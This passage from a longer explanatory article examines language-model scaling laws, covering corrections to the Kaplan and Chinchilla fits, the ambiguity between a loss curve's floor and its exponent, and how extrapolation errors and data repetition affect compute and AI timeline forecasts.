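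Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's parameter count, N, leaves out the embedding parameters, the tables that translate between tokens and the model's internal numbers. Pearce and Song estimate that embeddings make up half of all parameters in a model with 10 million non-embedding parameters, but well under 1% in a model the size of GPT-3. They assumed that Chinchilla's formula was true, rewrote it without the embedding parameters, and generated artificial training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range. A power law fitted to those curves had an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of the Chinchilla coefficients they used. The true relation in that range isn't a power law once the embedding parameters are left out, but it is close enough to a straight line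 on logarithmic axes to be mistaken for a power law.

Counting alone can therefore reproduce the 0.73, but it doesn't explain the raw 0.88. Porian and colleagues, who used about a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song's small training experiments, needed all the other corrections to get down to 0.50. Newer work also points towards tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable scaling laws for models as small as 4 million parameters. They saw no law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of hyperparameters at each scale, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. However, they were predicting loss rather than the best split between model size and data, so this doesn't rule out the counting explanation.

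Kaplan's mistakes also partly cancelled. The long warm-up and large batches made the losses of small models too high, while leaving out the output layer made their estimated compute too low. Porian and colleagues found that the resulting curve of best loss against compute nearly matches the fully corrected one. Over the range of the experiments, the old recipe could therefore predict roughly the right loss for a compute budget but still recommend the wrong model size.

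### A contradiction that was visible in 2020

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their formulas would eventually contradict each other. In one law, the best achievable loss falls with compute C as C^−0.050. In another, the lowest loss that any model can reach with D tokens falls as D^−0.095. If data grows only as about C^0.27, this limit falls as roughly C^−0.03. The loss predicted by the first law falls faster than the limit and must eventually drop below it.

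With the constants published in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020), a training budget of 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives a loss of 1.33 from about 1.5 trillion tokens. But the paper's law relating loss to dataset size puts the lowest possible loss with that much text at about 1.41.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) estimated that the two curves cross at around a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and described this point as many orders of magnitude away. Training GPT-3 took more than a third of that compute later that year.

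Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that the crossing might mark the point where a model has extracted all the reliable information in text. Chinchilla's result suggests instead that the crossing arose because they increased data too slowly as compute grew. If data grows as C^0.5, the limit falls as C^−0.0475, nearly parallel to the compute law's C^−0.050, and the contradiction almost disappears.

Finnveden's 2020 projection had already gone part of the way to the 2022 correction, without any new training runs, by using the data law. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* argued that larger models learn more from each token and so need fewer passes over the text, but can't make fewer than one. Under that law, the best model size grows with compute as C^0.57, which is two-thirds of the way from Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 to Chinchilla's 0.50.

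### Errors in the Chinchilla formula

The 2022 correction also contained an error. Hoffmann's paper used three methods to estimate the best ratio of training tokens to parameters. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the fitted formula gave about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods gave about 20, which is close to the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

Besiroglu and colleagues didn't have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a published scatter plot. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. One sign of a problem was the confidence interval for the size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, which was so narrow that it would have required around 600,000 training runs.

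Hoffmann's group confirmed that the cause was their fitting program, which averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. The result was so small that the program stopped too early. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 introduced a further error, inflating the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

| | Published | Corrected | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
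| Size coefficient | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| Size exponent | 0.34 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| Data coefficient | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| Data exponent | 0.28 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The corrected formula agrees with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, so it supports Chinchilla's main conclusion. It also shows that Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. Gopher's reducible loss is 0.18, of which 0.05 is due to its limited size and 0.13 to its limited text. Chinchilla's is 0.16, split evenly between the two. But the best ratio is still poorly known at large scale. Besiroglu and colleagues found that any ratio from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter is consistent with their fit at 10²⁶ FLOP and above.

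The bad coefficients hardly affect some forecasts of test scores. In the earlier hypothetical benchmark, two models have known scores of 40% and 60%, and the forecaster predicts the scores of two larger ones. At the largest budget, the published formula gives a loss of 1.75, which is impossible because it is below the corrected floor. But if the forecaster recalculates every loss with the corrected formula and refits the lines, the line in log reducible loss still predicts 80% and 100%. The predictions from the line in total loss change only from 70% and 75% to 69% and 73%. Most of the formula's error cancels out because the forecaster uses the same formula to calculate the losses of the known and future models.

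A forecast that depends on the actual value of the loss has no such protection. One example is Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which estimates how much compute a model would need to produce text indistinguishable from a person's. According to Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, correcting the Chinchilla fit brings forward the Direct Approach's dates for transformative AI.

### Opposite effects on two kinds of forecast

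A forecast that predicts a test score from compute will be too low if developers can divide that compute between model size and data better than the forecaster assumed, because they will reach a lower loss. The corrected formula gives a rough estimate of this error. The table starts from GPT-3's size and data and scales them up by two rules, one using Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 and the other using the 0.57 in Finnveden's projection. Each entry is the compute the rule needs divided by the compute the best split needs for the same loss.

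| Training compute (FLOP) | Size grows as C^0.73 | Size grows as C^0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 5 | 2 |
| 3 × 10²⁷ | 22 | 3 |

On a benchmark where ten times the compute adds 10 points, a forecaster who used Kaplan's exponent would be about 7 points too low at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 13 points too low at 3 × 10²⁷. Finnveden's rule would cost 3 and 5 points. This is why the discovery did so little harm to the 2020 projection. (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat the switch to Chinchilla's rule as an advance in training methods and estimate its compute-equivalent gain at 3.7 by 2023.)

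The second kind of forecast starts from the number of parameters. The best-known example is the neural network anchor in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the economy. According to Finnveden's summary, Cotra used the computing power of the human brain to estimate how many parameters a model would need to match a person on a task. A scaling law then gave the number of training examples for a model of that size. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of examples and by the compute per parameter for each example gave the total training compute. If each parameter needs more data than Cotra assumed, the compute estimate rises.

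In 2022, Finnveden reran a copy of this model with Chinchilla's figures. Data now grew in proportion to the parameter count, N, instead of as N^0.8, which raised the requirement for a trillion-parameter model from about 160 billion examples to 21.2 trillion. The median compute requirement rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 300 times. The 5th percentile rose by about 2 orders of magnitude and the 95th by about 3.5.

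Most of that increase comes from the higher requirement at a trillion parameters rather than from the exponent. For a model with 10¹⁵ parameters, the median requirement rose from 40 trillion examples to 21,000 trillion, a factor of about 530. The higher requirement at a trillion parameters accounts for a factor of 134, and the steeper growth from there to 10¹⁵ accounts for a factor of only 4. Updating only the exponent in Cotra's model would therefore have missed nearly all of the change.

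The same discovery therefore made one forecast more optimistic and the other much more pessimistic. *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* (Nardo, 2022) discusses this puzzle, and Nardo, replying to a reader, compared it to watching a friend run a marathon. She reaches halfway in an hour and a half, and then you learn that her shoelaces have been untied the whole time. You should now expect a faster finish, because she ran that well with a handicap and may still tie them. If you didn't know her halfway time, the untied laces would make you expect a slower finish.

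Forecasts from benchmark scores use the halfway time because they start from what badly proportioned models had already achieved. The neural network anchor doesn't, because its parameter count comes from the brain. Finnveden's recalculation changed the data requirement but kept that parameter count, which makes the 2.5 orders of magnitude less certain than they look. Chinchilla beat Gopher with a quarter of the parameters, so the size a model needs for a given level of performance depends on how much text it trains on. If the brain-based estimate was about right for models trained on little text, it is too high for models trained on twenty tokens per parameter, and a smaller model would also need less data.

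## How far a fitted loss curve can be trusted

Other researchers could find and correct the errors in the Chinchilla formula. Extrapolation is a harder problem, even when nobody makes a mistake, because many different curves may fit a hundred small runs about equally well and can still predict very different losses for a model hundreds of times larger. Even so, developers have made some very accurate forecasts of loss.

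### Two forecasts that worked

Soon after it began training GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss. It used no results from the run itself, only losses from smaller models, none of which had taken more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. To these it fitted a power law with a floor:

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

Here c is the irreducible loss, and b is negative, so loss falls as compute C grows. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy". According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the models on OpenAI's graph, including GPT-4, span about ten orders of magnitude of compute. The small runs therefore covered about six orders of magnitude, and OpenAI extrapolated the curve over the other four.

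Several conditions made GPT-4's loss easier to forecast. OpenAI trained every model with the same methodology, so the assumption of unchanging methods was true by design. It had also built its software and optimisation methods to behave predictably at all sizes, because tuning a model as large as GPT-4 by trial and error was impractical. OpenAI measured loss on its own internal codebase, a large body of text that was not in the training data, and chose loss because it is less noisy than other measures. The forecast did not involve a benchmark, so it tested only the first two assumptions, the accuracy of the fitted law and the power-law shape.

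It is hard to tell how accurate OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss was, because OpenAI published a graph but neither the fitted numbers nor the size of the error. McAleese's retrospective reads the final loss as about 1.2 bits per word and converts this to 1.73 in natural-logarithm units, well below the 1.87 that McAleese had forecast. But the conversion divides by 0.69 when it should multiply, and the correct figure is about 0.83. Even that figure can't be used to check McAleese's forecast, which was for general text, because GPT-4's loss was measured on code, which is much more predictable.

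The Marin project, which develops language models in the open, had a more recent success with Delphi, a series of models trained at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. According to the description of one of them, marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the team registered its forecast for the largest model in advance and came within 0.2% of the final loss. That model has 25 billion parameters and took 300 times as much compute as the forecast did. Here too the team used a single recipe for every size, with a rule that set the learning rate from the length of training.

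### Four sets of runs, refitted

*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) examines how much a forecast depends on which curve the fitting program happens to return, using four published sets of training runs.

| Runs | Number | Largest compute (FLOP) | 300 times that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 81 | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla, read off a published figure | 123 | 3 × 10²¹ | 9 × 10²³ |
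| Llama 3, read off a published figure | 133 | 10²² | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Apple's runs on a public collection of web text | 149 | 3.8 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

The standard way to fit such runs comes from Hoffmann and colleagues. The program searches for values of the floor, two coefficients and two exponents. For each set of values, it uses the formula to predict the loss of every run, then compares the logarithms of the predicted and actual losses. The fitting error is the average of these mismatches, with small ones squared and large ones counted only in proportion to their size, so that a few odd runs don't dominate.

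The program starts from a guess, adjusts the five numbers in whatever direction reduces the fitting error, and stops when no small step reduces it further. The result may not be the best fit, because a very different set of numbers could have a lower error. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore started from a grid of 4,500 guesses and kept the best result. This still does not guarantee the best fit, and nobody running the program can tell how much better another fit might have been.

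Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote a search algorithm that can check whether a fitted loss curve is the best possible fit. It divides the allowed values of the curve's five parameters into boxes, calculates a lower bound on the fitting error in each box, and discards every box that cannot contain a better fit than the best found so far. It then splits the remaining boxes and repeats the process until the best fit's error is as close to the lower bound as the user wants. The standard method, run from 3,125 starting guesses, gave fitting errors between 2% and 180% above the minimum found by this search.

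For each set of runs, they then searched for other values of the five numbers that fit the runs at least as well as the standard fit did. From the resulting curves, they picked the two that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the largest training compute, with 20 tokens per parameter. To reach the same loss, one curve required 14 times as much compute as the other in the best case and 146 times as much in the worst.

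These factors describe the extremes, and the method doesn't measure how probable those are. Part of the spread comes from imperfect fitting, because more rival fits fall within the tolerance when the standard fit's error is well above the minimum. But the search for rivals was a downhill search, which can miss some, so the true ranges are at least as wide as those found. Computing a guaranteed range for the five-number formula at such small tolerances would have exceeded the computing budget.

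Better fitting would not necessarily solve the problem. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves whose fitting errors were within 1% of the best possible and differed from each other by less than 0.12%. At 300 times the largest training compute, the curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in compute. This example shows only that such ambiguity can occur. The data had just ten points with 2% noise, and came from a curve that Mlodozeniec and Frei had designed, with a bend in the middle, so that several laws would fit it.

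Rival fits to the small Delphi runs differ by a factor of at least 14 in compute, but the team's own forecast missed the loss by only 0.2%. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, an error of that size at 10²³ FLOP corresponds to a difference of about 10% in compute. The extreme curves were therefore wrong. A forecaster who follows a sensible procedure may usually make predictions well inside the range of these fits, though one forecast can't establish how often.

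### Why different curves fit the same runs

The ambiguity arises because the floor and the exponent can compensate for each other. Over a limited range, a high floor with a steep fall above it looks much like a low floor with a gentle fall. Take two invented curves that agree at 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP:

| Compute (FLOP) | Floor 1.82, exponent 0.178 | Floor 1.60, exponent 0.137 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.93 | 2.93 |
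| 10²⁰ | 2.56 | 2.57 |
| 10²¹ | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| 3 × 10²³ | 2.00 | 1.93 |

Between 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP, the two curves never differ by more than about 0.6%, so a forecaster with noisy runs in that range could easily choose the wrong one. At 3 × 10²³ FLOP, 300 times the largest run, they differ by only 3.6%, but the curve with the higher floor takes 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach the same loss as the other, nearly 19 times as much compute.

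Lourie and colleagues saw the same thing in real training runs. They fitted several laws, each to a separate sample of 128 runs at four model sizes from 4 million to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed near the data, but their floors varied greatly. Far enough beyond the data, the difference between two laws' predictions is almost entirely the difference between their floors.

This affected a practical decision when Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put normalisation layers, the parts of a model that keep its internal numbers in a stable range. The fitted curves predicted that the design that did worse in the tests would eventually overtake the other, at sizes larger than any tested, but only if each design had its own floor rather than a shared one.

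The formula in N and D allows another trade, between the effects of size and data. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, consider studies in which every run uses the same ratio of tokens to parameters, k. If the two exponents are also equal, the terms merge:

$$\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(kN)^{\alpha}} = \frac{A + Bk^{-\alpha}}{N^{\alpha}}$$

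If every run uses the same ratio of text to parameters, and loss falls with the same exponent for both, the runs can't show how much of the improvement came from size and how much from text. Real exponents are rarely identical but often close, as in the corrected Chinchilla formula, which has 0.348 and 0.366. This ambiguity doesn't affect the forecast if the future model keeps the same ratio. It could badly distort a forecast for a model like the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, whose developers used nearly a hundred times as much text per parameter as Chinchilla's rule recommends.

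### Noise between runs and poorly tuned small models

Each point on these curves usually comes from a single training run, and repeating the run with different random starting values would give a slightly different loss. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to 485 published models. They put this variation at up to 4%, and they regard a 4% error as the best that forecasters typically achieve. By comparison, assuming that the large model would be no better than the best small one gave an average error of 18%.

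Four per cent must be close to a worst case for well-run training. The Delphi forecast came within 0.2% of the largest run's loss, which would have been mostly luck if a repeat of that run could easily have shifted the loss by several per cent. But a forecaster who relies on published models can't assume that every run was done well. In one family that Choshen and colleagues studied, the developers retrained a 6.9-billion-parameter model after fixing inconsistencies in their code, and the two versions differ in loss by 40%.

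A single bad run can ruin a fit to three or four models. Choshen and colleagues therefore recommend at least five, and often prefer several small models to one large one. They also found that using losses from partway through training helps, provided the forecaster discards the earliest ones. In two model families, leaving out the first 10 billion tokens of each run reduced the error from above 15% to between 4% and 10%.

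Poor tuning is a separate problem that repeating a run doesn't fix. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on a model with 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, they saw no law. With 64, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and they needed 256 for an accurate one.

Small models need such a long search because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. But each run of a small model takes little compute. If data grows in proportion to model size, training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 65,536 models with 4 million.

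### How the error grows with distance

An error in the exponent is almost invisible near the small runs and compounds from there. Suppose the curve is exactly right at the largest small run and has the right floor, but its exponent is γ̂ when the true exponent is γ. The forecaster wants a certain reduction in reducible loss and expects it to take m times as much compute. By the fitted curve, that would divide the reducible loss by m to the power γ̂. The true multiple, M, has to achieve the same reduction with the true exponent:

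$$M^{\gamma} = m^{\hat\gamma}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{M}{m} = m^{(\hat\gamma-\gamma)/\gamma}$$

The forecaster has underestimated the compute by a factor of M/m. The next table gives this factor for a fitted exponent of 0.18, close to what the corrected Chinchilla formula implies at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Expected increase in compute | True exponent 0.17 | True exponent 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
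| 10 times | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 300 times | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 times | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.3 | 16 |

An error of 0.01 is roughly one standard error for the corrected formula, so the middle column shows the effect of an ordinary estimation error. Zhao and Ren point out that the effect depends on the number of orders of magnitude extrapolated. Going from four orders to six adds as much error, on a logarithmic scale, as going from zero to two. They also note that estimating the floor adds uncertainty linked to that of the exponent, so the table understates the total uncertainty.

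Choshen and colleagues predicted the loss of the 175-billion-parameter model in Meta's OPT family from smaller OPT models, borrowing the size coefficient and exponent from another study. The error was 15% when the largest of the smaller models had 30 billion parameters, 25% when it had 13 billion, and 37% when it had 8.7 billion. With the same borrowed values, they predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to within 1% from a 1-billion-parameter one. Borrowed values can evidently work over a short extrapolation for one model family and fail for another.

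### From loss to compute, and from compute to dates

Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small error in loss corresponds to a large error in compute. The size of the compute error depends on the curve's floor, the level that loss approaches but never goes below. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, most studies that fit a power law with no floor find an exponent of about 0.05. On such a curve, a model whose loss is 1% too high needs about 1.2 times the compute to make up the difference, regardless of the model's size.

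If the loss curve has a floor, the compute equivalent to a 1% difference in loss grows with scale. Most of a large model's loss is irreducible, so 1% of the total is a large share of the part that more compute can remove. The table uses the corrected Chinchilla formula at 20 tokens per parameter and assumes that the largest training budgets grow fourfold every year, which is a round figure.

| Planned compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Compute needed if losses are 1% too high | Delay |
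|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.31 | 1.3 times | 2 months |
| 10²³ | 2.03 | 1.7 times | 5 months |
| 10²⁵ | 1.91 | 3.5 times | 11 months |
| 10²⁷ | 1.86 | 26 times | 2.4 years |

A 1% error would be hard to see on a graph like OpenAI's, but for a model of about GPT-4's scale, it could change when developers reach a given loss by most of a year. Mlodozeniec and Frei found larger gaps. If budgets grow fourfold each year, a factor of 14 means a delay of 1.9 years, and a factor of 146 means a delay of 3.6 years. If budgets only doubled each year, both delays would be twice as long.

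Forecasts of a test score at a fixed compute budget are affected much less, as they were by the errors in the Chinchilla formula. Suppose models at 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP score 40% and 60%, and the forecaster doesn't know which of the two invented curves is right. Extrapolating the score as a straight line in total loss gives 70% at 3 × 10²³ FLOP with one curve and 72% with the other. Using a straight line in the logarithm of reducible loss gives 85% with both. The choice of curve matters this little only if the known models lie on the fitted curve and the new model follows the same one.

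### Errors with a direction and errors without one

Poor tuning of small models usually makes a forecast too optimistic. It raises their losses more than those of larger models, which train well under a wider range of settings, so the fitted curve is too steep and predicts too low a loss for the next model up. The long warm-up in Kaplan's experiments handicapped small models in a similar way. Problems in the large run also make the forecast too optimistic. If the developer tuned the small models carefully but could not tune the large one, or if a fault spoils part of the large model's training, its loss will end up above a curve fitted to runs that went well.

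Neither random variation between runs nor the ambiguity between floor and exponent consistently biases forecasts in one direction. Setting the floor too low makes forecasts for very large models too optimistic, and setting it too high does the opposite, but the small runs can't show which mistake has occurred. These errors are a reason to widen the forecast range rather than shift it. Choshen and colleagues recorded the size of their errors but not the sign, so their results can't show whether published scaling laws tend to err in one direction.

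An error in predicted loss that is equally likely in either direction can delay a milestone by more than it can bring it forward. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and the corrected Chinchilla formula gives 10²⁵ FLOP as the compute needed to reach a certain loss. If actual losses are 4% lower than the formula gives at every scale, developers need only a thirty-first of that compute and reach the target about 2.5 years early. If losses are 4% higher, the target is much closer to the floor, so reaching it takes about 4,600 times the compute and happens six years late.

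## When loss stops following a simple power law

The rival fits in the previous section had different coefficients but the same shape, a power law with a floor. Some forecasters leave the floor out. Some training runs violate the curve's assumptions, for example by repeating the same text many times.

### The Pythia models with and without a floor

Pythia is a family of eight language models from the research group EleutherAI, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained the family twice, once on its standard text collection and once on a version without duplicates. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) fitted curves to the losses of the five smallest models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, and predicted the losses of the three largest. It measured loss on LAMBADA, a set of story passages whose last word the model has to predict.

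| Curve | Average error on the five small models (standard text) | On the three large models (standard text) | On the three large models (no duplicates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law without a floor | 4.7% | 22.0% | 22.1% |
| Power law with a floor | 2.7% | 5.9% | 10.2% |
| Power law with a floor and extra terms | 2.1% | 33.4% | 23.3% |

The curve without a floor predicted a loss about 0.50 too low for the 12-billion-parameter model, so the forecast was too optimistic. Adding a floor removed most of the error. Adding still more terms improved the fit to the small models but made the prediction much worse, because five models spanning a twentyfold range of sizes can't determine that many coefficients.

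This is one test text and three large models, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other families.

### How a missing floor distorts the exponent

The steepness of a loss curve on logarithmic axes equals its exponent only if the curve has no floor. If L is total loss, R is reducible loss and γ is the exponent with which R falls as compute C grows, then:

$$-\frac{d\ln L}{d\ln C} = \gamma\,\frac{R}{L}$$

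A straight line fitted to total loss therefore gives the exponent multiplied by the share of the loss that is reducible. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that leaving out the floor can easily make the fitted exponent less than half its true value. In six Pythia models, omitting it nearly halved the exponent for model size and made the mean squared error almost ten times as large.

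The straight line makes forecasts too optimistic, even though its exponent is too small, because it never flattens. The next table compares one of the previous section's invented curves, which has a floor of 1.82 and an exponent of 0.178, with a line without a floor that matches it at 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP.

| Compute (FLOP) | True loss | Line without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.56 | 2.60 |
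| 10²¹ | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| 3 × 10²³ | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.91 | 1.43 |

The line's exponent is 0.052, less than a third of the true exponent and close to the 0.05 reported by most studies that don't include a floor. The line is within 2% of the true loss across the fitted range, but at 3 × 10²³ FLOP it predicts a loss below the floor.

How much omitting the floor affects a forecast of test scores depends on whether the scores follow reducible loss or total loss. Given the previous section's scores of 40% at 10¹⁹ FLOP and 60% at 10²¹ FLOP, the line without a floor predicts 85% at 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If scores follow the logarithm of reducible loss, 85% is correct and omitting the floor does no harm, as Finnveden conjectured in 2020. If they follow the logarithm of total loss, the true score is 72% and the forecast is 13 points too high.

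### Why the floor is hard to estimate

No run ever reaches the floor, so a forecaster has to infer it from how quickly the improvements shrink. Take three runs, each with the same multiple of the previous one's compute. If the loss drops by Δ₁ between the first two and by Δ₂ between the last two, a power law with a floor gives:

$$L_\infty = L_3 - \frac{\Delta_2^2}{\Delta_1 - \Delta_2}$$

Here L₃ is the loss of the largest run. This calculation is a classical method due to Aitken, and Zhao and Ren use a version of it to get a starting guess for their fits. For the true losses in the table at 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP, the drops are 0.373 and 0.248, and the formula correctly gives 1.82.

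The estimate is sensitive to noise because its denominator is a small difference between two small differences. An error of 0.5% in the middle loss moves the estimated floor to 1.63 if the loss is too high, or to 1.94 if it is too low. Extra runs average out some of this noise, but Zhao and Ren argue that adding them within the same range of model sizes helps much less than widening that range.

A floor of 1.94 would make the capability forecast too low. It implies that no amount of compute could bring the loss below 1.94, but the true curve falls below that value at about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

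Noise can make a fitted floor too high, and so can holding one input fixed. Barkeshli and colleagues stress that the floor then depends on the value of that input. The Pythia models all trained on about 300 billion tokens, so a curve fitted to their sizes levels off at the best loss an enormous model could reach with that much text. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives about 1.95 for this loss, of which 0.13 comes from the limited text. A forecaster who used 1.95 as the floor for models trained on more text would rule out a loss of 1.91, which the same formula gives for a well-proportioned model at 10²⁵ FLOP.

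The floor can also reflect the limits of a training recipe rather than those of the text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes experiments with 200 million tokens of text and no limit on computing power. With suitable settings, loss fell as a power law in model size, and the floor of that law gave the best loss the recipe could reach. Averaging the predictions of several independently trained models lowered the floor significantly. The best combination of methods matched the baseline's loss with 5.17 times less data. A forecast that treated the first floor as the lowest loss achievable with 200 million tokens would have underestimated how far loss could fall.

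### Is it a power law at all?

Barkeshli and colleagues compared power laws with exponential curves, which also fall towards a floor but approach it much faster. In small models trained on web text, the power law's mean squared error was about 11 times lower when they varied model size and 53 times lower when they varied the amount of text. They got similar results on artificial data, including random walks on networks with no power-law structure. They tested how well each curve fitted the runs, not how well it predicted larger ones. The results make an exponential unlikely but don't rule out a curve that follows a power law for a while and then bends.

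Loss does depart slightly from a simple power law. In the Chinchilla runs, Barkeshli and colleagues found that the exponent for data ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6 depending on model size, while Hoffmann's formula uses one exponent for all sizes. Zhao and Ren fitted curves to Chinchilla runs with up to 4 billion parameters and used them to predict the loss of 23 larger runs. The average error was 1.3% for a power law and 0.8% for a quadratic in the logarithms of model size and data. But a quadratic can't level off towards a floor, so it must fail at some larger scale even though it predicted better over this short range.

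Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a more flexible curve, made of several power laws joined by smooth bends. With one bend it is:

$$L(x) = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left[1+\left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right]^{-c_1 f}$$

Here x is the model size, data or compute, and a is the loss floor. When x is far below d, the square bracket is close to 1 and the reducible loss falls with exponent c₀. When x is far above d, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. The number f sets how gradual the change is. Each further bend adds another bracket and three more numbers to estimate. With enough bends the formula can fit any smooth curve, so the real test is how well it predicts loss outside the range it was fitted to.

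Caballero and colleagues ran that test on a public collection of results in which the amount of training data varied. Their formula gave the best predictions on 75% of 20 language tasks, against 10% for the next best formula. The table averages only their results for loss, across five language models and five translation systems.

| Typical error in predicted loss | No floor | Floor | Floor and bends |
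|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.4% | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Translation systems | 22% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

For language models, nearly all the improvement came from adding the floor. For the smallest of the five, the power law with a floor was slightly better than the curve with bends. Bends mattered more in translation, and they matter for test scores, which often change direction more sharply than loss does.

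Even this formula can't predict a sharp bend that lies beyond the data. Caballero and colleagues trained a small model to add four-digit numbers and found a bend at about 415 training examples, after which performance improved much faster. They could extrapolate the rest of the curve only with results from at least 720 examples. Even in a noiseless simulation, they needed results up to 415 examples, almost exactly where the bend was. A forecast based on data from before such a bend underestimates improvement if the curve gets steeper and overestimates it if the curve gets flatter, and repeating the small runs doesn't show which will happen.

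### Reading the same text again

One predictable cause of flattening is the reuse of training text, which becomes necessary when a developer runs out of new text. The Chinchilla formula assumes that every training token is new. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of this reuse with more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they fixed the amount of text and varied the model's size and the number of passes over the text, or epochs. In another, they fixed the compute and varied how much of the text was new.

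Training on the same data a few times gives almost the same loss as training on an equal amount of new data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion tokens. About 20% more compute would make up the difference, according to the corrected Chinchilla formula.

To predict the effect of more passes, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the number of tokens in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number, D′:

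$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats, one less than the number of passes. The fitted value of R* is about 15. When R is small, a repeated token counts almost as much as a new one. As R grows, each further pass adds less, and the effective amount of data approaches 16 times the unique text.

| Passes over the text | Equivalent number of passes' worth of new text |
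|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16 |

A forecast that counts repeated tokens as new will therefore be slightly too high at four passes and far too high at forty. A forecast that allows only one pass will be too low. In the opening section's worked example, the model at 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP reached 69% instead of 80% when only 2 trillion tokens were available and each was used once. If the model has a trillion parameters and makes ten passes over the text, the same formula with D′ in place of D gives about 78%. The law also applies a similar discount to models that are too large for their text, and the 78% does not include it.

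### When repetition does harm

Too many passes over the same text can raise the loss, because the model starts to memorise that text and its predictions on other text get worse. This law leaves out that effect, called overfitting, and so never predicts that more passes will raise the loss. Muennighoff and colleagues saw overfitting in some runs, including ones with 44 passes, where their law predicted far too low a loss.

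Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that the errors of the 2023 law grow with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its text. They count repeated tokens in full, as if they were new, and add a separate penalty for overfitting. The simplest version is:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

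E is the irreducible loss, and P is a single fitted number. This version beat the 2023 law, even on the 2023 data. A four-number version also led to better training decisions. With 500 million tokens of text and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best choice under the 2023 law was a model with 950 million parameters, trained for seven passes. Under the new law, it was a model with 2.2 billion parameters, trained for three passes, which had a loss about 0.09 lower.

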